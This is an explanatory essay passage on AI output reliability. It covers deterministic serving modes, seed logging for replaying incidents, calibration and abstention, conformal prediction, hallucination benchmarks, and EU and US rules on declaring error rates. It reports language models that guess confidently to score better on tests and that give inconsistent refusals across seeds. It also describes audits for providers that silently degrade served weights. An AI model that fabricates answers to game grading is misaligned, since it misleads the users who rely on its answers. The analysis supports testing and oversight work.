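SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running language models, soon added deterministic modes based on batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues object that these modes slow every request in a batch even when only one needs to be repeatable. In their test, a server handling 11 ordinary requests produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed the whole batch to 415 tokens a second.

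Their alternative, LLM-42, checks the output afterwards and only where somebody has asked for repeatability:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the ordinary, fast way.
2. It recalculates them in a batch of fixed size, which always adds in the same order.
3. If the tokens match, it releases them to the user. If not, it keeps those before the first mismatch, takes the recalculated token at that point and continues from there.

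Checking is fast because the model can process existing tokens in parallel, while it must generate new ones one by one. More than half of requests needed no correction. The server still produced 911 tokens a second when one of 11 requests was repeatable.

Newer work weakens the case for limiting repeatability to a few requests. Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation comes from the software switching between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, chooses the kernels in advance to suit the expected traffic. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. On live traffic, Detent took less time with every request repeatable than LLM-42 did with only 2% of them repeatable, although LLM-42 was slightly faster for some bulk processing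 of long documents. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a fixed shape, so that most of the ordinary kernels can still be used.

A setting labelled "deterministic" may still not produce bit-identical results. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in vLLM and SGLang while varying the batch, how the server split up prompts, and how it reused earlier work. Three of the four set-ups passed every comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, but all four failed some comparisons in every category with Gemma 3 4B. The tests compared the model's raw scores, so a mismatch does not necessarily change any words, but a company that relies on such a mode should test it on its own model. Qin and colleagues' own engine passed all 5,488 comparisons and comes with a formal proof, though it is slower than ordinary serving.

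### Which tokens rounding can change

In *Beyond Reproducibility* (January 2026), Fu, Martínez and colleagues examined token probabilities rather than the generated text. They ran each prompt 50 times alongside different sets of other prompts, using four main models and four types of GPU. For about 90% of the probabilities they examined, the highest and lowest values over the 50 runs differed by less than 0.01%. Nearly all the larger variations were in tokens with probabilities between about 0.1 and 0.9.

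Rounding disturbs all of a model's raw scores about equally, but the resulting probabilities change most when no token is clearly the most likely. With only two possible tokens, a small change δ in the difference between their scores changes a token's probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. If δ is 0.1, a probability of 0.5 moves by about 0.025, but a probability of 0.99 moves by only about 0.001.

Rounding also affects sampled text, because it shifts the probabilities the software draws from. Fu and colleagues suggest that counting the undecided tokens in a single run may be enough to estimate how vulnerable an answer is. They tested only models with up to 12 billion parameters, each on a single GPU, so larger systems could behave differently.

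Repeated runs can also differ in whether a model refuses a harmful request. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each reply as refusal, partial help or full compliance. At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference, but the label differed between seeds for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model tested. Larsen attributes this partly to rounding and partly to labelling mistakes.

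### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi and colleagues argue that forcing a model to give one fixed output hides the information a safety tester needs most. A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and a rare answer may be the dangerous one. A tester who sees a single refusal at temperature 0 might conclude that the model is safe, even if it would comply once in every 100 sampled attempts.

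Larsen found that between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed category at least once across all 20 settings. For one model, a single run matched the majority of its 20 runs only 92.5% of the time. The unstable prompts were mostly borderline. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable group, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts was very unstable. Still, a test that runs each prompt once will misjudge some prompts.

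But the objection applies to always choosing the most probable token, not to making a run repeatable. Joshi and colleagues treat the two as the same. One of their main experiments compared a single answer at temperature 0 with a majority vote over ten sampled answers, and the vote held up better when they reworded the questions. This is a good reason to sample more than once, but not a reason to make the samples unrepeatable.

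A tester can vary the seed to explore the model's behaviour and record each seed to replay any interesting response. By the rule of three, about 300 seeds give a 95% chance of seeing a response that occurs once in 100 runs. If seed 217 produces instructions for a weapon, an engineer can use that seed to reproduce the response and study it. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documentation includes an example of sampling with a fixed seed at a temperature of 0.7. Xin and colleagues reproduced 512 sampled maths solutions bit for bit in different batches.

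However, the software has to support this properly. Xin and colleagues found that seeded answers in SGLang's deterministic mode changed when another request in the batch used different sampling settings.

Joshi and colleagues also warn that if a system is deterministic, an attack that works once will work again. This is a good reason not to give every user the same seed. A provider can instead use a fresh seed for each request and log it, so that outputs still vary but can be replayed. Joshi and colleagues do accept deterministic modes for debugging and for checking that an update has not broken anything.

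More fundamentally, a repeatable system can give the same wrong answer every time. In the maths test, SGLang's deterministic mode produced exactly the same text at every level of load and answered 93.63% of problems correctly, so it got the same 84 problems wrong every time. Repeated identical answers can mislead a user who asks again as a check, because the agreement adds no evidence that the answer is right.

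### What to record

To replay a run, engineers need a record of everything that could have varied. The table is adapted from Hydari and Iqbal's classification of sources of variation in agents, with details from the work on rounding.

| Source of variation | What to record | How to replay it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Seed, temperature and other sampling settings | Reuse the same values |
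| Model | Exact version of the weights | Keep old versions available |
| Input | Everything the model received, including hidden instructions, memory, retrieved documents and the list of tools | Supply the saved input instead of assembling it again |
| Calculation | Serving software and its settings, number format, type and number of GPUs | Use the same set-up in a tested deterministic mode |
| Agent software | Version, rules for interpreting output, retries and time limits | Run the same version with the same timing |
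| Outside world | Every tool call and reply, web pages as they stood, and the time | Play back the saved replies |

The deterministic mode has to be on when the incident happens. Switching it on afterwards makes new runs repeatable, but they may all differ from the run that went wrong. If the mode was off during the incident, investigators can still feed the saved output back through the model and calculate the probability of each token. This won't recreate the original rounding, but it can show that the agent was almost equally likely to choose "refund" or "escalate".

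Saved tool replies work only as long as the agent makes the same calls. If a fix leads it to search for a different booking, the log contains no reply to play back. Engineers then need a copy of the database as it was during the original run, or a simulated version of the tool.

An outsider may also want to check that a model came from the data and code its developer names. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) proposes that people should be able to rebuild a model bit for bit. That would require the training code, data, settings, random numbers, software and hardware details. Hatta finds that no current framework for open AI guarantees this, even when a developer releases every component. The cost of repeating the training is a further obstacle for large language models.

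### When the model sits behind a company's interface

Most customers of AI companies can record inputs, outputs and tool replies, but they can't access the weights or the servers. Joshi and colleagues describe two aids that OpenAI has provided: a seed the customer can set, and a "system fingerprint" that helps reveal changes in the set-up behind the interface. Even with these, OpenAI promises only "mostly consistent" outputs, and a seed can't control how the company batches requests.

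Such customers can still check whether the distribution of outputs has stayed the same by sending a fixed set of prompts every week and comparing the results. With 200 runs of a prompt each week, for example, they have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 80%. The test can show that something changed, but it can't identify the cause.

If the company serves an open model, customers can check much more, because they can run the same model themselves. Karvonen and colleagues compare the provider's tokens with those a trusted copy of the model would choose from the same seed. Over 98% normally match, and the mismatches mostly occur where the model scored two tokens almost equally. A provider that cuts costs by storing the weights less precisely causes more and larger mismatches. The method detected one severe form of this loss of precision almost perfectly from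 300 tokens. It also works without a shared seed if the customer sends requests at temperature 0.

For closed models, a provider could prove mathematically that it ran the promised model without revealing the weights. But one method that Karvonen and colleagues cite takes about 44 minutes per token, even for a small model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the computation by requiring proofs for only a random sample of requests. Suppose a provider cheats on 10% of requests, and each check of a dishonest reply has a 1% chance of exposing it. Each audit then has a 0.1% chance of detecting the cheating, so about 3,000 audits would detect it with 95% probability, however many requests the provider handles.

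None of these methods lets a customer replay a past incident on a closed model, because only the company that runs the model has the old weights and the records of how its servers handled the request. A customer who may need to investigate an incident should get the company to agree in advance to keep both.

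## Reporting how likely each output is to be wrong

Replaying a run helps an investigator after something has gone wrong, while a confidence estimate for each output can show people which ones they should check before acting on them.

Suppose two systems each handle 1,000 cases and get 900 right. System A reports 90% confidence in every case. System B reports 99% confidence in 800 cases, of which it gets 792 right, and 54% in the other 200, of which it gets 108 right. Both systems' confidence levels match their accuracy, and a provider could truthfully declare a 10% error rate for either. But a hospital with time to check only 200 cases would find 92 of System B's 100 errors by checking the cases with 54% confidence. With System A, it would have to pick cases at random and would find about 20 errors.

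### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration error measures how far stated confidence is from actual results. Testers group the outputs by confidence, find the gap in each group between the stated confidence and the share of outputs that were right, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. Systems A and B both have a calibration error of zero. System C gives the same answers as System B but reports 80% confidence where System B reports 54%. System C's gap is zero for 800 cases and 26 percentage points for the other 200, so its calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 26 = 5.2 points.

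The result depends on how testers form the groups. Suppose a system is right 95% of the time when it reports 85% confidence, and 85% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. Testers who group the two levels separately will find a gap of 10 points in each group. If the two levels are equally common, testers who put everything above 80% into one group will find no gap.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is the AUROC from the sepsis studies, applied to right and wrong answers instead of sick and healthy patients. In System B, 88% of the right answers have 99% confidence and 92% of the wrong ones have 54%, so the right answer has higher confidence with probability 0.88 × 0.92 = 0.81. Ties have probability 0.18 and add half of that, 0.09, which brings the discrimination to 0.90.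 In System A every pair is a tie, so its discrimination is 0.5, the same as guessing.

The Brier score is the average, over all outputs, of the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). A lower score is better. For System A, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
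| Stated confidence | 90% | 99% or 54% | 99% or 80% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 5.2 points |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.071 |

If an answer has a true chance p of being right and the system reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The second term is zero only when q equals p, so a system cannot improve its expected score by exaggerating or understating its confidence. The first term depends on how hard the cases are. A system that is right 99% of the time and always reports 99% has a Brier score of 0.0099, much better than System B's, but its reports don't help users choose which answers to check. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between systems tested on the same cases.

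System C is easy to fix. Once the provider knows that outputs marked 80% are right only 54% of the time, it can display 54% instead, which turns System C into System B. Relabelling can't help System A, because its confidence doesn't distinguish one case from another. Someone choosing a system to support human checking should therefore look at discrimination first.

### Declining to answer

A system with good discrimination can abstain when its confidence is low, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. This lowers the error rate among the cases it answers but leaves more cases for somebody else. Suppose a calibrated system handles 1,000 cases and reports 99% confidence on 500, 95% on 200, 85% on 200 and 45% on 100. If it answers all of them, it can be expected to make about 100 errors, a rate of 10%. If it passes the 100 cases with 45% confidence to a person, it can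 be expected to make about 45 errors in the remaining 900, a rate of 5%.

| Answers only above | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 80% | 900 | 45 | 5% | 45 |
| 90% | 700 | 15 | 2.1% | 215 |
| 97% | 500 | 5 | 1% | 405 |

Abstaining on the first 100 cases avoids 55 errors and withholds 45 right answers. Raising the threshold from 90% to 97% avoids only 10 more errors and withholds another 190 right answers.

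The best threshold depends on how much an error costs compared with a human check. If an error costs ten times as much as a check, answering a case with confidence p has an expected cost of 10(1 − p), while passing it to a person costs 1, so the system should answer only when its confidence is above 90%. The total cost in the example is then 300 + 150 = 450, compared with 1,000 if the system answered everything and 550 at either of the other two thresholds.

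This assumes that the person is right about every case the system passes on. Cases that are hard for the system may be hard for people too, and if people get 20% of them wrong, the best threshold falls to 70%. A system can also abstain more often for some groups than for others. If the skin-cancer checker declined 5% of photographs of light skin and 40% of photographs of dark skin, its error rates could look equal while people with dark skin got much less use out of it.

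### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to turn a system's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Suppose a program assigns a probability to each of several skin diagnoses:

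1. Doctors diagnose 99 photographs that the developers did not use for training. These are the calibration cases.
2. For each one, the developers calculate a score, which is 1 minus the probability the program gave to the true diagnosis. A high score means the program gave the truth little weight.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th, because 90% of (99 + 1) is 90. Say that score is 0.85.
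4. For each new photograph, the program lists every diagnosis whose score would be at most 0.85, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

If the program gives a new photograph a 70% chance of showing a harmless mole, a 22% chance of showing a melanoma and an 8% chance of showing another cancer, the set contains the first two diagnoses. If it gives a harmless mole a 97% chance, the set contains only that diagnosis.

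The guarantee assumes that the new photograph comes from the same mix as the 99 calibration cases. Its score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the score is at most 0.85 and the set includes the true diagnosis. The guarantee holds even for a poor program, which reaches the same 90% by listing more diagnoses.

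The 90%, called the coverage, is an average over new patients and over all the sets of calibration cases the developers might have drawn. The finished program's true coverage will usually be between 83% and 95% with 99 calibration cases, and within about 0.6 percentage points of 90% with 10,000.

An average of this kind can hide a complete failure on a rare condition. If 1% of users have melanoma, the program could leave melanoma out of every set and still include the right diagnosis for 90% of users. Developers can calibrate separately on melanomas, or on photographs of dark skin, so that the guarantee holds within each group, but they need enough cases from each. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that they cannot extend the guarantee to every individual, conditional on that person's exact characteristics,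 if the data may follow any continuous distribution.

The guarantee, like a measured error rate, no longer holds when the cases change. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 92% of sharp photographs and 52% of blurred ones, raising the share of blurred photographs from 5% to 40% lowers coverage from 90% to 76%. Some versions of the method correct for a change in the mix of inputs by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. These versions require an estimate of how the mix has changed, and they do not help if doctors revise what counts as melanoma.

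A hospital might also misread the 90% as the accuracy of sets with a single diagnosis. Suppose 600 of 1,000 sets contain one diagnosis, and 80 of these are wrong, while 20 of the 400 longer sets leave out the right answer. Coverage is 90%, but if the hospital lets the program act alone on the single-diagnosis sets, the program will be wrong in 13% of those cases.

### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain by answering "I don't know", but models often produce a plausible falsehood instead, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

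Their explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate when judging whether a statement is valid. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a newly pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Hallucination is still avoidable, since later training could teach the model to decline to answer.

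Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often fails to do so because developers optimise models for tests that give no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. It scores 60 if it admits what it doesn't know and an average of 68 if it guesses, but guessing also produces an average of 32 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth gave partial credit, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination.

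Their remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence above which a model should answer. A right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. A model with a chance p of being right then expects to gain

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 points for 75%, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the model that guesses scores 68 − 32 = 36 and the one that admits ignorance still scores 60.

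Several school and university entrance exams have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that each question's instructions should state the threshold, because otherwise the top-scoring model shifts from one that guesses freely to one that is cautious as the penalty grows, and no model is best in general. They also say the penalties should go into the main benchmarks that developers compete on, not just into specialised tests of hallucination. Testers could then ask the same questions with several thresholds and check that the error rate falls as the threshold rises.

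*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests products that look up documents before answering. It applies a penalty of 4 for wrong answers, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 80%, but does not tell the products about the penalty. This shows how often the products abstain as customers receive them, but a product built to answer whenever its confidence is above 50% will score badly even if it applies that threshold perfectly.

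The algebra shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, but not how much of models' guessing comes from grading. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, did not train one model under each scheme and compare them. They acknowledge that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad, and that a model can express uncertainty in other ways, such as leaving out a doubtful detail.

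### Current hallucination rates

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that does penalise wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* for Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and models get one attempt at each without tools such as web search. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to giving 1 point for each correct answer and deducting 1 point for each wrong answer.

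The best net score rose quickly, from 4.8 in the original paper to 44 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in September 2026, on the same 6,000 questions. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy. On the newer set, its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67.

The company calculates its "hallucination rate" by dividing the number of wrong answers by an unusual denominator, the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only partly. The table combines this page's figures with those in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Some entries are approximate because they are calculated from the published scores, and the last column leaves out partly correct answers.

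| Model | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly ("hallucination rate") | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 4% | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2's hallucination rate of 57% is more than four times the share of its answers that are wrong. News reports can lead readers to confuse the two figures. Voss (2026) writes in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that the model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time". Since the same article implies that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, its wrong answers made up at most 2.3% of all questions. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates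 of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models, again as shares of the questions they did not answer correctly.

The hallucination rate is useful for judging how often a model declines to answer when it can't answer correctly, but it is a poor way to choose between models. A model that answered 99% of questions correctly and got the rest wrong would have a rate of 100%. On the older question set, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer most questions.

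The choice between models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Out of every 100 questions, Claude Fable 5.2 answers 21 more correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about seven more incorrectly. Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a right one does good. The questions are hard and the models cannot look anything up, so these rates do not apply directly to everyday use.

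System cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model, show the same trade-off. Anthropic reports in the card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that, on factual questions without search, the model abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card, reports that Claude Mythos Preview was right on 60.1% of a set of difficult questions and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. That is 31% of the questions it answered, or 68% of those it did not get right, which is the definition Artificial Analysis uses.

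At least one prominent ranking has moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues proposed. Since October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) has given accuracy on AA-Omniscience a 10% weight in its main index and avoiding hallucination a 5% weight. With those weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would gain from a guess only if its chance of being right were above about 58%. But another 10% of the index comes from a set of hard questions on which a model gets credit only for right answers, so guessing on those still raises its expected score.

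### Whether a model's stated confidence can be trusted

Users can ask a language model how confident it is, but they may learn very little from a small model's reply. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, gave nearly the maximum more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right. These models therefore resemble System A, but are also overconfident.

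Models often contain better information about whether their answers are right than their stated confidence reflects. The same paper notes that the spread of a model's token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than its stated percentage does. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates from a model's internal activity how likely its answer is to be right, then adjusts that activity so that the stated confidence matches the estimate. This method reduced calibration error in every model tested. It requires access to the model's internals, so customers of a closed model depend on the provider to apply it.

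Customers can instead ask a question several times and see how often the answers agree. Kalai and colleagues cite studies that detect hallucinations from inconsistent answers. But this method misses errors that a model repeats every time, as the Mixtral model often did.

Larger models do better, but unevenly. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and compared their stated confidence by Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than a calibrated baseline that guessed at random. This can happen because a model that is right 70% of the time but always reports 100% confidence scores 0.30, while someone who guesses among four options and always reports 25% has an expected score of 0.19.

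Two models beat the human tester, but one tester is a weak standard for human ability. Larger models and more reasoning effort generally helped. Newer models were not always better calibrated, though they generally were in the Princeton study of agents.

A model's stated confidence can be somewhat informative even at the limits of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open mathematical problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. They excluded 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The discrimination of its stated odds was 0.714, meaning that when a problem it solved was compared with one it didn't, the solved problem had the higher odds about 71% of the time. This is well below System B's 0.90, but the model had already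 left out problems it thought it was unlikely to settle, which makes the rest harder to tell apart. Discrimination depends only on the order of the odds, so the score would be the same if all of them were 20 points too high.

Anyone relying on a model's confidence therefore has to compare it with results on their own kind of case, which takes many cases. If a model reports 80% confidence on 20 questions and gets 16 right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy at that level runs from 56% to 94%. By the rule of three, a company that wants to stop checking outputs marked 99% would first need to see about 300 of them in a row without an error.

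## Declaring the error rate: what the law asks and what a useful statement contains

Most hospitals and nearly all app users cannot test a system on hundreds of their own cases before relying on it, so they depend on the error rate the provider declares and on whatever rules govern that declaration.

### Accuracy duties in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires "high-risk" systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. High-risk systems are those that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy levels and the metrics used to measure them in the instructions for use.

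Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that when the European Commission requested technical standards for the Act, it explained that "accuracy" means how well a system performs its intended task, not the statistical measure of the same name. The provider of a skin-cancer checker can therefore declare sensitivity and specificity instead of the share of all cases the checker gets right. This is sensible, but it also lets providers choose the metrics that suit them.

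Article 13 requires the instructions to state the accuracy that users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate".

Annex IV covers the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities. This documentation contains more than the instructions do, but includes each item only as far as it applies to the system.

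| Information | Instructions for use | Technical documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy and metrics | Yes | Yes |
| Accuracy for particular groups | When appropriate | Yes |
| Why the metrics suit the system | No | Yes |
| Dated and signed test reports | No | Yes |
| Confidence interval | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A provider may therefore have to work out how its checker performs on dark skin, yet be free to withhold the figure from the hospital that buys it if the provider can argue that the figure was not "appropriate" for the instructions. The hospital can ask for the technical documentation, but the provider only has to show it to the authorities.

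Without a confidence interval, readers also cannot tell how precise the declared figure is. A provider could declare a sensitivity of 90% after its checker caught 18 of 20 melanomas in a test, though the 95% interval for that result runs from 68% to 99%. The Act's separate requirement for representative test data might rule out such a small test, but a reader of the instructions could not tell how small the test was.

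In most cases, providers assess their own compliance. Some systems, including many medical devices, need an assessment by an outside body. National authorities can fine providers that break the rules.

### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed all of these duties.

| Systems | Examples | Original date | New date |
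|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | Education, law enforcement, public services | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products, or their safety components, under the laws listed in Annex I | Medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A skin-cancer checker would probably fall into the second group, because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

Machinery was also in that group until the amendment moved it to a part of Annex I where the Act mostly doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

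Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company could therefore release a checker in July 2028 and never have to declare its accuracy under the Act, as long as it did not change the design significantly, though medical-device law would still apply. This gives providers a small incentive not to improve an old system, but most AI products change too often for the exemption to last long.

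The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay. National authorities were also behind in setting up the bodies that would oversee and assess compliance.

### The missing accuracy standard

Since the Act gives no numbers, it relies on "harmonised standards" to explain how providers can comply. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. Following a standard is voluntary, but once it appears in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it has met the corresponding legal requirement.

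The planned standard for accuracy was prEN 18229-2. An early project page for the *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, describes this Part 2 as covering accuracy and robustness. It has since become a standard on transparency, and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July list from Portail Qualité in Luxembourg, includes it under its new title. A later DIN page still has the old title, but the abstract describes transparency, so the draft, dated January 2027, probably won't help with measuring accuracy.

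Accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5) now have separate projects, which began on 4 August 2026, less than a month after the EU postponed the duties. In August, DIN listed no draft of either part. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 4 will contain requirements and guidance for AI systems in any sector. The August start left just under 16 months to write, consult on and publish the standard before the first systems had to comply.

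The process may go faster than usual. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that they can skip the formal vote on a delayed AI standard if the public consultation is positive. They will then address any comments in the next version, so the first edition could contain faults that reviewers have already pointed out.

A narrower draft standard, prEN 18281, is further along. It covers how to evaluate the accuracy of computer vision systems, and DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it as open for public comment from April to June 2026. It could help anyone testing a skin-cancer checker.

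Even a finished standard is unlikely to specify how many missed melanomas are too many. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, concludes that standards may not be able to set metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. Standards should instead require providers to show that the ones they chose are appropriate, and should explain how to measure and report accuracy reliably. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly expect a procedural standard that would leave the value judgements to providers and ultimately to the authorities.

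A procedural standard could still help a lot. For example, if it required every provider to report both kinds of error with confidence intervals, buyers could compare products even without an official pass mark.

### Medical devices and hospital software in the United States

Some US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) labelling rules for particular types of medical device are more specific than the AI Act. For example, the labelling for software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion is suspicious for cancer must describe the intended patients and the situations in which the software may fail, such as poor images or certain groups of patients (21 CFR 892.2060). It must also summarise the test methods, data and results, with a breakdown by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

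In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance recommending similar information for AI-enabled devices in general. Such guidance doesn't bind manufacturers.

Many of the predictive tools in hospitals' record software never go through FDA review. The main federal disclosure rule for these tools came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies health-records software. Certification is voluntary, but the National Law Review reports that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products.

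Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 pieces of information about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists many of them, including who paid for the tool, which patients it is for, how its developer validated it, and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that users must be able to reach a plain-language description from within the software. People often call this information a "model card", and the California Attorney General (2026) compared it to a nutrition label.

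ONC proposed in December 2025 to abolish the model card requirement, and it finalised the change in October 2026. The final rule is otherwise milder than the proposal, removing 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The model card requirement ends on 28 December 2026, the effective date given in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

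ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the cards while treating patients. It also said that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. A large majority of public comments opposed the change.

Nonalgorithmic replies that the cards were mainly for the people who buy and oversee a hospital's software, not for a doctor on a night shift. This seems right. If one buyer reads a card and rejects a poor sepsis model, patients across the hospital benefit even if no doctor ever opens the card, so low readership among doctors is weak evidence that the cards were useless. However, the rule was less than two years old, and ONC had also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed the change, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

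Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on it, while a small rural hospital may have to take what the supplier offers.

### Error rates in court

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a technique's "known or potential rate of error" among the factors a judge should consider before admitting scientific evidence. It is only one factor, so judges can admit a method whose error rate nobody has measured.

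The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology took a stricter view in its 2016 report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. The council examined methods such as fingerprint comparison, in which an examiner decides whether two samples have the same source. It argued that long experience could not show that such a method was valid, and that researchers had to test examiners on samples whose true source was known and count the mistakes.

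It also wanted juries to hear the upper 95% confidence bound on the false-positive rate. In an FBI study of fingerprints, examiners wrongly declared a match in six of 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, or about 1 in 600, with an upper bound of 1 in 306. A study by the Miami-Dade police found 42 such errors in 995 comparisons, or about 1 in 24, with an upper bound of 1 in 18, although many of those errors may have been clerical. A jury that heard only the FBI's figure would think fingerprint evidence much more reliable than a jury that heard both.

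The error rate also depends on how undecided cases are counted. In a study of marks on cartridge cases, examiners made 2,178 comparisons of cases fired from different guns. They wrongly declared a match in 22 and answered "inconclusive" in 735. The error rate is about 1 in 99 if the total includes the inconclusive answers, and 1 in 66 if it doesn't. The council left them out because an inconclusive answer isn't a claim that could be wrong. The error rate of an AI system that declines hard cases depends on the same choice.

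The Department of Justice did not adopt the council's recommendations on which forensic evidence courts should admit. In August 2025, the federal courts' rules committee published a proposal to hold some machine-generated evidence to the same standard as expert testimony.

The court rule has a clear advantage over the AI Act's instructions for use because it lets the defendant, who bears the consequences of an error, challenge the error rate before anyone relies on it.

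### A model declaration

A provider could combine the best features of these rules on one page. The example below uses the invented skin-cancer checker, with the same error rates as before.

| Item | Declaration |
|---|---|
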